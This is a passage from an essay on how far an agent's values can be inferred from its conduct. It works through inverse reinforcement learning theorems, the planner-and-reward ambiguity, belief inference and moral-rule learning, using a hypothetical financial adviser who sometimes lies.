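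Observers who rely on changed transitions must assume that the penalty for an act in a given state doesn't depend on what the act leads to. That is plausible for an absolute prohibition on lying, but many people think a successful lie is worse than a failed one. Observers can sometimes accommodate this view by including more history in the state, for example by distinguishing clients deceived by a lie from clients who misunderstood the truth.

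Changing the discount factor is more effective, because the shaping term contains it. For another adviser with γ = 0.5, the plain outcome reward's penalty of 1.11 at the next step is equivalent to only 0.56 now, so the rate of lying rises to about 10 percent. Under Reward A it stays at about 2 percent, because the penalty is immediate. The shaped reward from the table also no longer matches Reward A. It still gives 1 when a client innocently misunderstands, but the later penalty is discounted to 0.56, so this adviser would benefit overall from the misunderstanding.

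Rolland and colleagues give the exact condition under which comparing conduct at two discount factors in one environment determines the reward. Roughly, the available actions must differ enough in where they lead. The small adviser example does not meet this condition, even though the comparison separates Reward A from the outcome reward. A new client asks a question at every second step whatever the adviser does, so the adviser's conduct can't show whether the adviser enjoys being asked.

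Comparing two agents is also difficult in practice, because the observer has to know that they share the same values. With two human advisers, it is hard to see how anyone could be sure of this without already knowing their values. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one agent as its environment changes, which is more realistic but still requires the agent's values to stay the same.

#### The approach of a deadline

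One agent's conduct may be enough to identify its reward if the agent is working towards a known end date. Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kim and others, show that the way a policy changes as the end approaches can determine the reward up to a constant. The reward must stay the same over time, and the agent's actions must have sufficiently varied effects. In the adviser's last consultation before retirement, for example, Reward A still discourages lying. Under the plain outcome reward, the penalty would come after the adviser had left, so the adviser would lie half the time.

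But the theorem also requires the observer to know how the agent values the final state. An adviser who cared about clients would presumably still mind leaving one deceived on the last day before retirement. To interpret honesty in that day's consultation as a dislike of lying, the observer has to assume the adviser doesn't care what happens to clients afterward, which is part of what the observer wanted to find out.

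#### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh let the observer design the environments. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a square y on the way is slightly rewarding too. Moving the walls shows that the agent values y and prefers it when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four steps away.

An experimenter who can make any action lead to any state can first find the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states, with many pairs in each environment. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent, which shows where the state's value lies between the two extremes. The number of environments needed grows with the logarithm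 of the ratio of the number of states to the permitted error. For 32 states and an error of 1 percent of the range, about 17 environments would be enough.

This recovers the reward up to its scale and a constant, unless the reward is the same everywhere. Amin and Singh think such complete control of an environment is unrealistic, and they also study more limited experimenters, who can only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze. Their result also assumes that the reward depends only on the state. An experimenter using it on the adviser would miss an objection to lying itself, unless the states recorded who had lied.

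#### What no number of environments reveals

Sometimes observing more settings doesn't help at all. Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of an environment changes regardless of what the agent does, no number of agents is enough to identify the reward. Their examples include the weather and stock market fluctuations. An adviser would give the same advice whether she hoped the market would rise or crash. The same applies to serious moral concerns. An adviser whose work has no effect on world poverty might care about it deeply or not at all, and only an opportunity to do something about it would show which.

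### When the leftover ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine what different kinds of conduct leave open when rewards can depend on the whole transition, including the state that results. For noisily rational agents, they find one ambiguity besides potential shaping. If half of the adviser's lies succeed, a penalty of 1 for every lie has the same effect as a penalty of 2 for every successful lie and none for the failures, because only the average penalty affects the adviser's choice. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a failed attempt at wrongdoing is as blameworthy as a successful one, and conduct in this environment can't show which view the adviser holds. Whether such ambiguities matter depends on what the observer wants to do with the reward.

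For many purposes, neither ambiguity does any harm. Skalse and Abate show that all the remaining candidate rewards rank every possible policy in the same order, as long as the transitions and discount factor stay the same. A company could use any of them to train an assistant for the same job without going wrong. Even an imperfectly trained assistant would rank no lower under the true reward than under the recovered one, because both rewards put mistakes in the same order of severity.

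Perfectly rational conduct is less informative. If the adviser always tells the truth, an observer can't tell whether silence would be the next best option or the worst, so an assistant relying on those observations may choose a worse alternative when it falls short of the best policy. Skalse and Abate find that this problem arises in every environment except those with one state and two actions. Even to identify the optimal policies, the observer needs to see an agent that sometimes takes each of the best actions because, as with permissible options, seeing one taken doesn't show which others were just as good.

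Skalse and Abate offer no such reassurance when the environment changes. They also stress that their guarantee depends on the agent really being noisily rational, which they consider unrealistic for people. (What happens when the observer is wrong about how the agent turns values into actions is a separate problem.)

However, predicting conduct in a new environment doesn't always require recovering the full reward. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which every reward that fits the conduct observed in two settings also leads to optimal conduct in a third. In one of their tests, wind pushes an agent around a grid. The wind changes on its own, so the reward can't be identified. But after observing agents under four wind patterns, they recovered a reward that was wrong in places and still produced the right policy under a new pattern. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, data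 from two levels of economic volatility were enough to predict the firm's choices at a much higher level.

They could even recover the firm's reward exactly once they assumed it was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment). A short list like this makes the weights much easier to find, but it has to include the right items, like Dietrich and List's list of admissible properties.

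### Recovering the reward behind a language model

Language models are an unusually good test of these methods because researchers can know the true reward. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to reconstruct the reward model from the language model's answers alone.

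One method recovers a reward by comparing a trained language model with the version from before training. In the method's model of training, an answer becomes more likely in proportion to exp(R/β), where R is its reward and β controls how far training may move the language model from its starting point. The reward is therefore β times the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become, plus an unknown constant for each prompt. A separate network is trained to pick out the trained model's answer from a set of five, where the other four come from the earlier version. The network's scores serve as the recovered reward.

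Beigi and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, with five reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, so the 0.89 in their abstract is the best of the five results. The recovered and true rewards ranked pairs of answers in the same order in 84 to 88 percent of cases. The researchers then trained a new model on each recovered reward. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new model's answers to the original's 46 to 49 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no preference.

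The theory suggests why these results are good. The method treats a prompt as a state and a whole answer as a single action. Because no later states follow, potential shaping can only add a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The full ambiguity would return for an AI agent that takes many steps, each of which affects the next. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can produce the same policy, and say they need only one that faithfully explains how training changed the model's behavior.

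A recovered reward can still help identify what training encouraged by accident. Beigi and colleagues broke theirs down into features and looked for those that contributed unusually strongly to answers they already knew to be bad. For a model that had learned to write at excessive length, they found 22 such features, including restatement, padding and unnecessary caveats. The method requires existing examples of the bad behavior, so it is less likely to reveal a fault nobody has thought of.

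If the adviser were a language model, the method might show that training had rewarded truthful answers, but not whether the model had come to care about truth, clients' beliefs or approval. The 12 to 16 percent of pairs on which the rewards disagreed are also a concern because they could easily include a rare type of question where honesty has drawbacks.

### Where the analogy with moral frameworks stops

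Potential shaping resembles consequentializing. Both turn an apparent objection to an act into an objection to an outcome, without changing what the agent does. Choosing V to be zero does the reverse, much as deontologizing does. Unlike the philosophical constructions, the theorems specify exactly how much freedom remains and which new settings would remove it.

But a reward tells us how much an agent will give up to get or avoid something, not why. Suppose an experimenter knew for certain that the adviser's reward for lying is −1 in every state. The adviser might think that lying treats clients as mere means, or that an outcome is worse if it includes one's own lie. Or the adviser might have had a strict upbringing and never thought about it. Any of these would explain the same −1.

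Adding up rewards over time also assumes a substantive moral view. An adviser maximizing Reward A would tell one lie now to avoid telling two at the next step, because the later lies carry a discounted penalty of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, compared with 1 for lying now. Most deontologists would refuse. If the two lies were seven steps away, their penalty would fall to 0.96 and the adviser would refuse too, but a deontologist's refusal has nothing to do with the delay. An observer who fitted Reward A to a deontologist's ordinary consultations would therefore predict the wrong act in the first case and the right act for the wrong reason in the second. Rolland and colleagues note more generally that no reward function can express certain tasks, and they set this problem aside by assuming that the agent is maximizing some reward.

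A reward also doesn't distinguish duties from preferences. If a noisily rational adviser tells the truth 95 percent of the time and stays silent the other 5 percent, the inferred reward for silence is about 3λ lower than the reward for telling the truth, whether the adviser thinks silence is wrong or prefers to be frank.

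## What the observer must assume about mistakes, beliefs and simplicity

Suppose the observer now watches the adviser in 100 consultations, all of different kinds, and the adviser lies in two of them. The adviser may be strictly honest and have slipped twice, or may have perfectly followed a framework that permits lying in exactly those two cases.

The second reading fits the record better. An adviser who makes random mistakes 2 percent of the time would produce this exact record about once in 18,000 tries, while an adviser who follows the framework with two exceptions would produce it every time. But there are 4,950 ways to choose two cases out of 100, and an observer who had no reason to expect these two exceptions should count that against the second reading.

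One even-handed way of doing this makes the two readings tie exactly. If the observer thinks every rate of slipping from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, the record's probability, averaged over those rates, is 1 in 499,950. If the observer also thinks every number of permitted lies from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and every choice of cases for a given number is equally likely, the framework that matches the record has a prior probability of 1/101 × 1/4,950, which is also 1 in 499,950. The two figures stay equal for any number of consultations and any number of lies.

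A random slip probably wouldn't recur if either situation came up again, but people's mistakes are often systematic. If the adviser told both lies to their two richest clients, they may think it acceptable to lie to the rich, or they may lose their nerve when the commission is large. Either way, the adviser would lie again in the same situation.

### Planners and rewards

The methods of inverse reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming how the agent chooses, usually that it is noisily rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without any such assumption. They call the procedure that turns an agent's reward into its conduct a *planner*. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, bias and weakness of will. They generously suppose that the observer already knows the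 agent's whole policy π, so nothing remains to predict. The observer then looks for a planner p and a reward R that fit together to give the policy:

p(R) = π

For any policy π and any reward, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner can ignore the reward and output π. Observed conduct therefore rules out some combinations of planner and reward, but never a reward by itself. The adviser's true reward could be the ruin of every client, or something unrelated to the clients.

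Here are four pairs that fit the adviser who lied to the two richest clients. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three degenerate.

| Planner | Reward | Mistakes in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best act, except when the commission is very large | −1 for each lie | 2 |
| Always takes the act with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the adviser does, 0 for anything else | 0 |
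| Always takes the act with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the adviser does, 0 for anything else | 100 |
| Follows the adviser's policy whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | 0, since nothing matters |

In the third row, the adviser hates everything they do, including telling the truth, and always picks the option they consider worst. Nobody would believe this of a real adviser, but the conduct is the same in every row.

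Changing the environment often narrows down the reward when the planner is known, but not when the planner is unknown, because an unknown planner could prescribe any conduct in the new environment too. The possible harm is also large. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem from Tom Everitt and others, which implies that whatever an assistant does on the adviser's behalf, its action would be at least half as bad as the worst one available under some reward that fits the adviser's conduct. In a single choice between lying and telling the truth, for example, an assistant who tosses a coin can expect to lose half of what is at stake, and an assistant who favours either option could lose more.

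Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of Hume's point that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is". The comparison is a little loose, because what the adviser values is a fact about the adviser, whether or not the adviser ought to value it. It fits better when the observer wants to help, because deciding which of the adviser's acts were mistakes also determines what a helpful assistant ought to do differently.

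### Why the simplest pair may not be the sensible one

When many hypotheses fit their data, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. They argue that preferring simple hypotheses won't solve the observer's problem, and some invented numbers make their argument easier to follow.

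1. Suppose the shortest program for the adviser's policy is 1,000 bits long.
2. Anyone who has a program for a fitting pair can get the policy by adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. If this instruction takes 20 bits, no fitting pair can be shorter than 980 bits. Otherwise there would be a program for the policy shorter than 1,000 bits.
3. Now take the program for the policy and add "do this whatever the reward" and a reward of zero. If these additions take 30 bits, the planner that ignores its reward belongs to a pair of at most 1,030 bits.
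4. This pair is therefore within 50 bits of the shortest pair there could possibly be. Similar additions to the policy produce the other two degenerate pairs.

A second argument is that if a planner and a reward fit the observed conduct, so do the opposite reward and a planner that does the opposite of what its reward recommends. Reversing both takes only a short instruction, so the two pairs have descriptions of nearly the same length. For example, "maximize a score that loses a point for each lie" is about as long as "minimize a score that gains a point for each lie". An adviser who tells the truth could therefore be one who values honesty or one who values lying but is very bad at it.

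These arguments show that some absurd pairs are very simple. But a preference for simplicity would favor them over the sensible pair only if the sensible pair is noticeably more complex, which Armstrong and Mindermann state only as a conjecture. They give three reasons. First, human error is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to reproduce effects like this exactly. Second, people disagree about which acts are mistakes, so any particular list of mistakes reflects choices that the conduct doesn't determine. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive people's preferences from their behavior and haven't found one.

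### How far the result reaches

None of the three reasons is conclusive. Human error is complex, so the sensible pair is long, but the policy must be long too, because it includes all the errors. Perhaps the shortest program for the policy computes what a person wants and how the person goes wrong. In that case the sensible pair might have 980 bits and the degenerate one 1,030. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves the probability for each extra bit, so a difference of 50 bits would favour the sensible pair by about a thousand trillion to one.

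The argument also seems to prove too much, because a parallel argument would make simplicity useless in physics, and few people accept that conclusion. Physicists explain the history of the universe with laws and initial conditions. One could instead posit empty initial conditions and a single law that everything which in fact happens will happen. This pair is only slightly longer than the shortest description of the history, and physicists haven't yet found the complete laws either.

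A defender of the conjecture can reply that the sensible pair also determines how serious the adviser's mistake is in every possible situation. For the degenerate pairs this is trivial to calculate, because the adviser is always perfect or always as bad as possible. A program for the sensible pair must therefore contain enough information to generate both the policy and a detailed map of mistakes. Unless the map is easy to derive from the policy, that program will be longer than one for the policy alone. This is the best argument for the conjecture, but it depends on whether such an easy derivation exists, which nobody knows.

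Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also count how long a program takes to run, but a planner that ignores its reward runs about as fast as the policy does. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But one could still meet that requirement with a degenerate pair by splitting the situations into two groups, using a planner that ignores the reward in one group and a reward for doing whatever was done in the other. The measure also depends on the programming language. One could design a language that gives the sensible pair the shortest possible name, and a difference of a few dozen bits between pairs can easily change from one reasonable language to another.

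The first result, that conduct alone never rules out a reward, is certain. The claim that simplicity will select the wrong pair is an unproven conjecture. The reversal argument holds even if that conjecture is false, but it shows only that the two opposite pairs have similar lengths, and a bias of a few bits could still favour either of them.

An observer who only wants to predict the adviser's acts doesn't need to choose between the fitting pairs, because they all predict the same acts. The choice matters to someone who wants to help or correct the adviser, or to build a machine with the same values. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of manipulative advertising, where a person sees an advert and buys the product. A system that assumes the buyer is rational will infer that the buyer really likes the product and show more adverts, while one that assumes the advert overrode the buyer's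 judgement should stop.

### Beliefs as a third unknown

So far the observer has known what the adviser believed. An observer who knows only that two of the 100 statements were false can't tell whether either was a lie, because the adviser may have believed both.

An adviser's beliefs can also make one framework look like another. An outcome-based adviser would normally lie to the swindler who is about to mislead ten people. But suppose the adviser thinks that 50 clients would stop believing true advice if the lie came out. If the adviser gives discovery a probability q, the adviser expects the lie to cause 1 + 50q false beliefs. The adviser refuses to lie whenever this exceeds ten, which happens when q is above 0.18. An outcome-based adviser who expects every lie to come out will therefore refuse, just as an act-based adviser would. A case with 60 victims would distinguish the two, because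 the outcome-based adviser would then lie, unless that adviser also expects a bigger case to cause a bigger scandal.

Lewis's swapped interpretations showed that a change in beliefs can exactly cancel a change in values, and this can also happen with ordinary motives. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which fits two explanations with opposite rewards and opposite beliefs. If she wants money, she presumably trusts the cards and expects to win. If she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by losing, she presumably trusts his confidence and expects to lose.

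Moral beliefs cause a similar difficulty. One adviser is 70 percent sure that only honesty matters and 30 percent sure that only clients' welfare does, and weighs the two accordingly. Another is sure of their values and gives honesty a weight of 70 and welfare 30. They will act alike until someone gives them a good moral argument, which might completely change how the first adviser acts but leaves the second with nothing to learn. An observer would have to see the first adviser learn something, or seek advice, to tell them apart.

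*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and machine learning researchers deal with unknown beliefs. In these models, an agent's beliefs are its estimates of where each action leads. With 32 states and three options in each, the paper's formula gives 3,137 unknown numbers for the discount factor, rewards and beliefs, while the policy supplies only 64 known numbers. The true number of unknowns is slightly smaller because the probabilities for each action must add up to 1. Even a perfect record of a noisily rational agent's conduct therefore leaves nearly everything undetermined unless the observer makes further assumptions.

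One option is to assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players, who choose where to aim each serve. Researchers can reasonably assume that a server wants to win the game, so they set the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing. With some restrictions on the form that beliefs can take, they can then infer how the server thinks serve direction affects the chance of winning. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports a more general theorem. For almost all environments that meet certain conditions, if an agent's utility is known and it responds nearly optimally to a wide range of changes in its surroundings, its behavior reveals an approximate model of how it thinks the relevant parts of the world work. The model is more accurate the closer the agent comes to perfect performance.

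In the swindler example, an observer who knew that the adviser cared only about minimizing the number of false beliefs could work out how likely the adviser thought discovery was by varying the number of people the swindler was about to mislead. An adviser who began lying at 26 victims must put the probability of discovery at about 0.5, because 1 + 50 × 0.5 = 26. But an observer who already knew that much about the adviser's values would have little left to learn about the adviser's framework.

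Economists more often make the opposite choice and assume the beliefs. Under *rational expectations*, an agent's beliefs match the real probabilities, which researchers can estimate from data. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and it could badly mislead someone observing the adviser. Suppose only 5 percent of lies are discovered. The lie to the swindler would then cause only 3.5 false beliefs on average, so an observer who assumed rational expectations would expect any outcome-based adviser to tell it. If an outcome-based adviser refused because they overestimated the risk of discovery, the observer would wrongly conclude that the adviser objected to lying as such.

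#### Measuring beliefs separately

With a machine, researchers can try to measure beliefs directly instead of assuming them. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the language model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small text-based grid, where it had to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. If the model walked into a wall, it might have been wrong about its position, valued the wrong thing or failed to act on what it knew. The researchers estimated the model's beliefs using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activity. They then fitted values to the model's choices, assuming noisy rationality, and calculated how much value each action lost compared with the best action given the estimated beliefs.

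Over 3,194 decisions, the model's average loss was 0.467 when it had to act immediately and 0.268 when it could reason first. Its beliefs about its position, as measured with probes, didn't become more precise after reasoning and if anything became vaguer. Reasoning therefore seems to have brought the model's actions closer to its beliefs and values without improving the beliefs.

But the planner is still an assumption, and the fitted values don't predict the model's actions very well. In situations they hadn't been fitted to, they predicted 29 percent of actions before reasoning and 45 percent after it, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four directions. Some of the model's apparent failures to act on its values may therefore be failures of the fitting to find those values. In three illustrative cases, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and chose it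 anyway, which is harder to explain by a false belief. Okcu and colleagues note that their measurements don't by themselves identify the cause of each failure.

### What kind of mistakes to expect

Noisy rationality also assumes that mistakes are random, and rarer the worse they are by the agent's own standards. This assumption fails when mistakes are systematic. If an adviser hates lying but panics and lies whenever a client threatens to sue, an observer who expects only random mistakes will conclude that the adviser doesn't mind lying to such clients. More observations of the same kind will make the observer more confident of this.

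Inexperience is another source of mistakes. If both lies came in the adviser's first week, the adviser may have been finding out how clients react. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who watches an agent that is still learning to get what it wants. They consider *no-regret* learners, whose average shortfall from what they could have achieved shrinks towards zero, and learners that gradually approach noisy rationality. For each kind, they prove either that a method of inference will work to some degree or that no such guarantee is possible.

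The observer can infer different things depending on the kind of learner they assume. A no-regret learner eventually reveals only which act is best, as a perfectly rational agent does, while a noisily rational one also reveals by how much. If the adviser stopped lying after the first week, an observer who assumes a no-regret learner can infer only that honesty now suits the adviser best. The observer can't tell whether the adviser came to value honesty or learned that clients check.

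### Interpretive charity

Philosophers of interpretation have a general rule for dividing conduct into beliefs, values and mistakes. Donald Davidson considered an interpreter listening to someone who speaks an unknown language. The meaning of the speaker's sentences depends on the speaker's beliefs, and the only evidence of those beliefs is what the speaker says and does. To get started, the interpreter has to assume that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent by the interpreter's own standards. Davidson thought this assumption, called charity, was unavoidable, because if a creature's beliefs seemed to us mostly false, we would have no reason to think it had beliefs at all.

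David Lewis posed a similar problem about a man called Karl, whose physical makeup the interpreter knows completely. In Lewis's version of charity, the interpreter looks for beliefs and desires that would be reasonable given the agent's life, which allows for more error by the agent than Davidson's version does. If Karl grew up among people who told him false stories, the interpreter should expect him to believe those stories.

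Charity gives a good reason to reject the reversed pair. If wanting something partly consists in tending to bring it about, then an adviser who always does what they supposedly want least doesn't have the wants attributed to them. On this view, anyone who proposes the reversed pair has misunderstood what a value is. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a *normative assumption*, meaning one about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Observation can't supply such assumptions, but this one is about as safe as they get.

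The principle of charity is less useful for interpreting the adviser's two lies, because it supports both readings. An observer who wants to attribute good values should say that the adviser is honest and slipped, while one who wants to attribute good reasoning should say that the adviser's framework permits those lies. To decide, the observer has to know whether bad values or weak wills are more common in people like the adviser, which the principle doesn't specify.

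Charity misleads the observer most when an agent's values really are alien. Suppose an adviser sincerely holds that one must never tell the truth to anyone who asks the same question twice, and the two clients who heard lies had both done so. A charitable observer will classify the lies as lapses, perhaps due to irritation, and suggest time off. After the break, the adviser will lie to the next person who repeats a question. The observer will keep interpreting the adviser's strange values as ordinary values plus mistakes, and will find more mistakes the stranger the values are.

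Lewis allows evidence about an agent's life to override the presumption that the agent has ordinary values. With people, an interpreter knows roughly how lives like Karl's usually turn out. An AI system may have learned from an enormous amount of human text and then from rewards that no person has experienced, and it is unclear what something with that history would reasonably want.

Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is a more practical form of charity. The observer treats a system as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want, and continues as long as this predicts its behavior well. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* points out that Dennett's purpose is prediction, whereas someone who wants to satisfy a person's preferences has to find out what they are. Good predictions can't reveal this, because the honest adviser who slips when the stakes are high and the adviser who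 thinks it fine to lie to the rich will act identically.

### How people infer rules from a few examples

People attribute rules and values to each other all the time, so they must rely on some assumptions of this kind. Psychologists have tried to identify these assumptions by showing participants examples of someone breaking an unfamiliar rule and asking what the rule prohibits. An *act-based* rule prohibits intentionally producing an outcome but not allowing it to happen, while an *outcome-based* rule prohibits both. For advisers, an act-based rule might be "don't deceive clients", and an outcome-based one "don't leave clients deceived", which would also prohibit letting a client's own misunderstanding stand.

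Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, explain people's inferences with the *size principle*, which psychologists first used to explain how children learn words. For example, if a friend secretly chooses a four-sided or an eight-sided die and rolls a 3, a 2 and a 4, either die could have produced these numbers, but an eight-sided die would probably have rolled something above 4 by now.

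Suppose a client could end up with a false belief in eight ways. The adviser causes the belief in four of them and merely fails to correct it in the other four. The act-based rule covers the first four cases, and the outcome-based rule covers all eight. A trainer who knows the rule gives three examples of violations, choosing at random each time from everything the rule covers. In all three, the adviser caused the false belief.

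- If the rule is act-based, the probability of these three examples is (1/4)³ = 1/64.
- If the rule is outcome-based, it is (1/8)³ = 1/512.

The examples favour the act-based rule by 8 to 1. Someone who thought the two rules equally likely beforehand should now be about 89 percent sure that the rule is act-based. One example of an adviser breaking the rule by failing to correct a mistake would reduce that probability to zero.

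Participants in the experiments by Nichols and colleagues favoured act-based rules more strongly than this calculation suggests. Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that participants inferred a rule was act-based after one example of someone intentionally causing an outcome. In the adviser case, one example would favour the act-based rule by only 2 to 1, so an observer using the size principle alone should still give the outcome-based rule a one-in-three chance. The exact odds depend on how many cases each rule covers, but participants probably also expected act-based rules before seeing any examples.

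Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn this expectation, though it may be innate. Most rules people encounter are act-based, so people form an *overhypothesis*, a generalization about what rules are usually like. Nelson Goodman introduced the idea with bags of marbles. A person who has opened several bags and found that the marbles in each are all one colour will expect a new bag to contain only red marbles after drawing one red marble from it. Someone who has learned many act-based rules can similarly generalize from a single violation of a new rule. If Ayars and Nichols are right, people raised with mostly outcome-based rules should have the opposite bias.

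In *Rational rules*, Nichols extends this account to the assumption that whatever a moral system doesn't forbid is permitted. That assumption is convenient for a child learning household rules. An observer who relied on it would assume that the adviser considers an act permissible until there was evidence otherwise, and the adviser may never have occasion to provide it.

#### Why the principle doesn't carry over to conduct

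The figure of 8 to 1 depends on how the trainer chose the examples. If the trainer had picked three situations without regard to the rule and then said whether each was a violation, both rules would have given the same three answers, so the examples would have favoured neither.

The cases in a conduct record are much more like examples that arise by chance than examples chosen by a teacher. Clients arrive with whatever questions they have, and nobody selects them to illustrate the adviser's framework. If the adviser tells the truth in three cases where a lie would have caused a false belief, the act-based and outcome-based frameworks both predict this equally strongly. An observer who inferred from these cases that the adviser is probably act-based would be misapplying a principle that works for deliberate teaching. It would be useful to know whether people make this mistake, because they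 learn most of their moral rules partly from teaching and partly from watching.

The size principle is also not firmly established as a description of people. In *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, Peterson (2017) says it is far from settled whether the principle deserves the status of a psychological law.

### Whether these assumptions are true of the agent

An observer can make a reasonable assumption and still reach a false conclusion about the agent. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir studied how people come to hold *parochial* rules, such as rules that protect only members of their own group. They show that a learner who makes sound statistical inferences, with no prejudice in favour of any group, will acquire a parochial rule if the examples are consistent with one. For example, a child who hears only about harms to classmates may reasonably conclude that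 the rule covers only classmates, though the teacher may have meant it to cover everyone.

The philosopher Daniel Herrmann has argued that learning theory gives no reason to prefer simple hypotheses, because algorithms that favour complex ones could learn just as efficiently. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that his argument leaves out essential features of the algorithms he criticizes, and that no such "anti-Occam" algorithms exist once those features are included. But they defend Occam algorithms as a practical basis for learning, not as proof that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. Even if they are right, learning in this sense means predicting new cases, which cannot help an observer choose between the pairs of planner and reward that fit the observed conduct, because those pairs all make the same predictions.

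Some assumptions are tested regularly. A person who expected everyone to be quonest, telling the truth only up to a certain sum, would make many wrong predictions and would probably change their mind. This is a good reason to trust people's ordinary expectations about unobserved cases, at least for agents like the ones they have known, but a much weaker reason to trust their judgements about which acts are mistakes. Someone who always attributes lies to weakness and someone who always attributes them to bad principles can both predict other people's lies correctly all their lives.

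Agreement between observers doesn't settle the matter either, because it is incomplete. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about who is being irrational, and infer that people must share normative assumptions. But they also cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and another in which participants disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, with some changing their answers after hearing an argument. If people's views of their own mistakes can change like this, an observer can't treat a person's account of which acts were mistakes as final.

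Observers sometimes don't need to choose between explanations that fit the same conduct. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an AI might take in a new situation under any of the models of the world that fit its past behaviour, without choosing one model. An employer could treat the adviser's two lies in the same way. If the employer is only deciding whether to give the adviser additional rich clients, it doesn't matter whether the adviser gave in to temptation or followed a principle, since more lies are likely on both readings. If the employer is deciding whether the adviser needs closer supervision or a different set of values, the answer depends on which reading is right, and the 100 consultations fit both equally well.

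## What new cases can separate

An observer who can learn nothing more from the old consultations can wait for new ones or arrange them. Lying, leaving a client with a false belief, and risking disapproval always went together in the original twenty. To distinguish the frameworks, a new case has to separate at least one of these from the others while changing as little else as possible. Here are three candidates.

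1. Someone else has already misled the client. The adviser can correct the mistake and lose a commission, or say nothing. Nobody will ever know that the adviser noticed.
2. A colleague is about to lie to five clients, who will all believe him. The adviser can stop him only by lying to him. The firm will find out, and it disapproves of lying to colleagues for any reason.
3. The adviser can earn a commission by deceiving a client with a lie that nobody could ever discover.

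| Case | Act-based | Outcome-based | Approval-based | Pairs it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client already misled | Either option | Correct the mistake | Either option | Outcome from act, outcome from approval |
| One lie prevents five | Don't lie | Lie | Don't lie | Outcome from act, outcome from approval |
| Undiscoverable lie | Don't lie | Don't lie | Either option | Approval from act, approval from outcome |

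No single case here separates all three frameworks, but the third case together with either of the others does. The results in the table also depend on the details of the cases. If the firm would applaud the adviser for stopping the colleague, an approval-based adviser would lie too, and the second case would separate the act-based framework from the other two.

A case is most informative when each framework requires a different action. Suppose that advisers depart from what their framework requires 2 percent of the time. A refusal to lie to the colleague is then 49 times as likely under the act-based framework as under the outcome-based one (98 percent against 2 percent). In the first case, the act-based framework permits both silence and correction, and perhaps half of the advisers who hold it would correct the mistake out of kindness. Silence would then favour the act-based framework by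 25 to 1, but a correction would favour the outcome-based one by only about 2 to 1.

The observer should also keep raising the number of lies prevented, because a moderate deontologist might refuse to tell one lie to prevent five but tell one to prevent fifty. However, no series of refusals can show that the prohibition is absolute.

Suppose the adviser does lie to the colleague. The adviser may care about the five clients, or may simply not mind lying to colleagues. To find out which, the observer needs another case in which the same lie would prevent nothing. An adviser who tells that lie too probably wasn't thinking about the clients.

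### Sacrificial dilemmas

For a long time, most psychologists who studied moral judgment worked without this sort of control. Their standard test was the sacrificial dilemma. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one or, in another version, pushes a person off a footbridge to stop it. Psychologists call accepting the sacrifice a "utilitarian" answer and rejecting it a "deontological" one.

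But Patil et al. (2021) explain that people can accept the sacrifice either because they have thought carefully about the outcome or because the idea of harming someone bothers them less than it bothers others. Several studies found that people with more psychopathic traits give more "utilitarian" answers, probably not out of concern for humanity. Kahane et al. (2015) concluded that these answers don't reflect an impartial concern for the greater good.

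#### Process dissociation

*Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) separates the two reasons using *process dissociation*, a technique from memory research. Participants judge two kinds of dilemma. In an *incongruent* dilemma, causing harm leads to the better outcome, so concern for outcomes counts in favor of it and aversion to harm counts against it. In a *congruent* dilemma, causing harm leads to the worse outcome, so both count against it.

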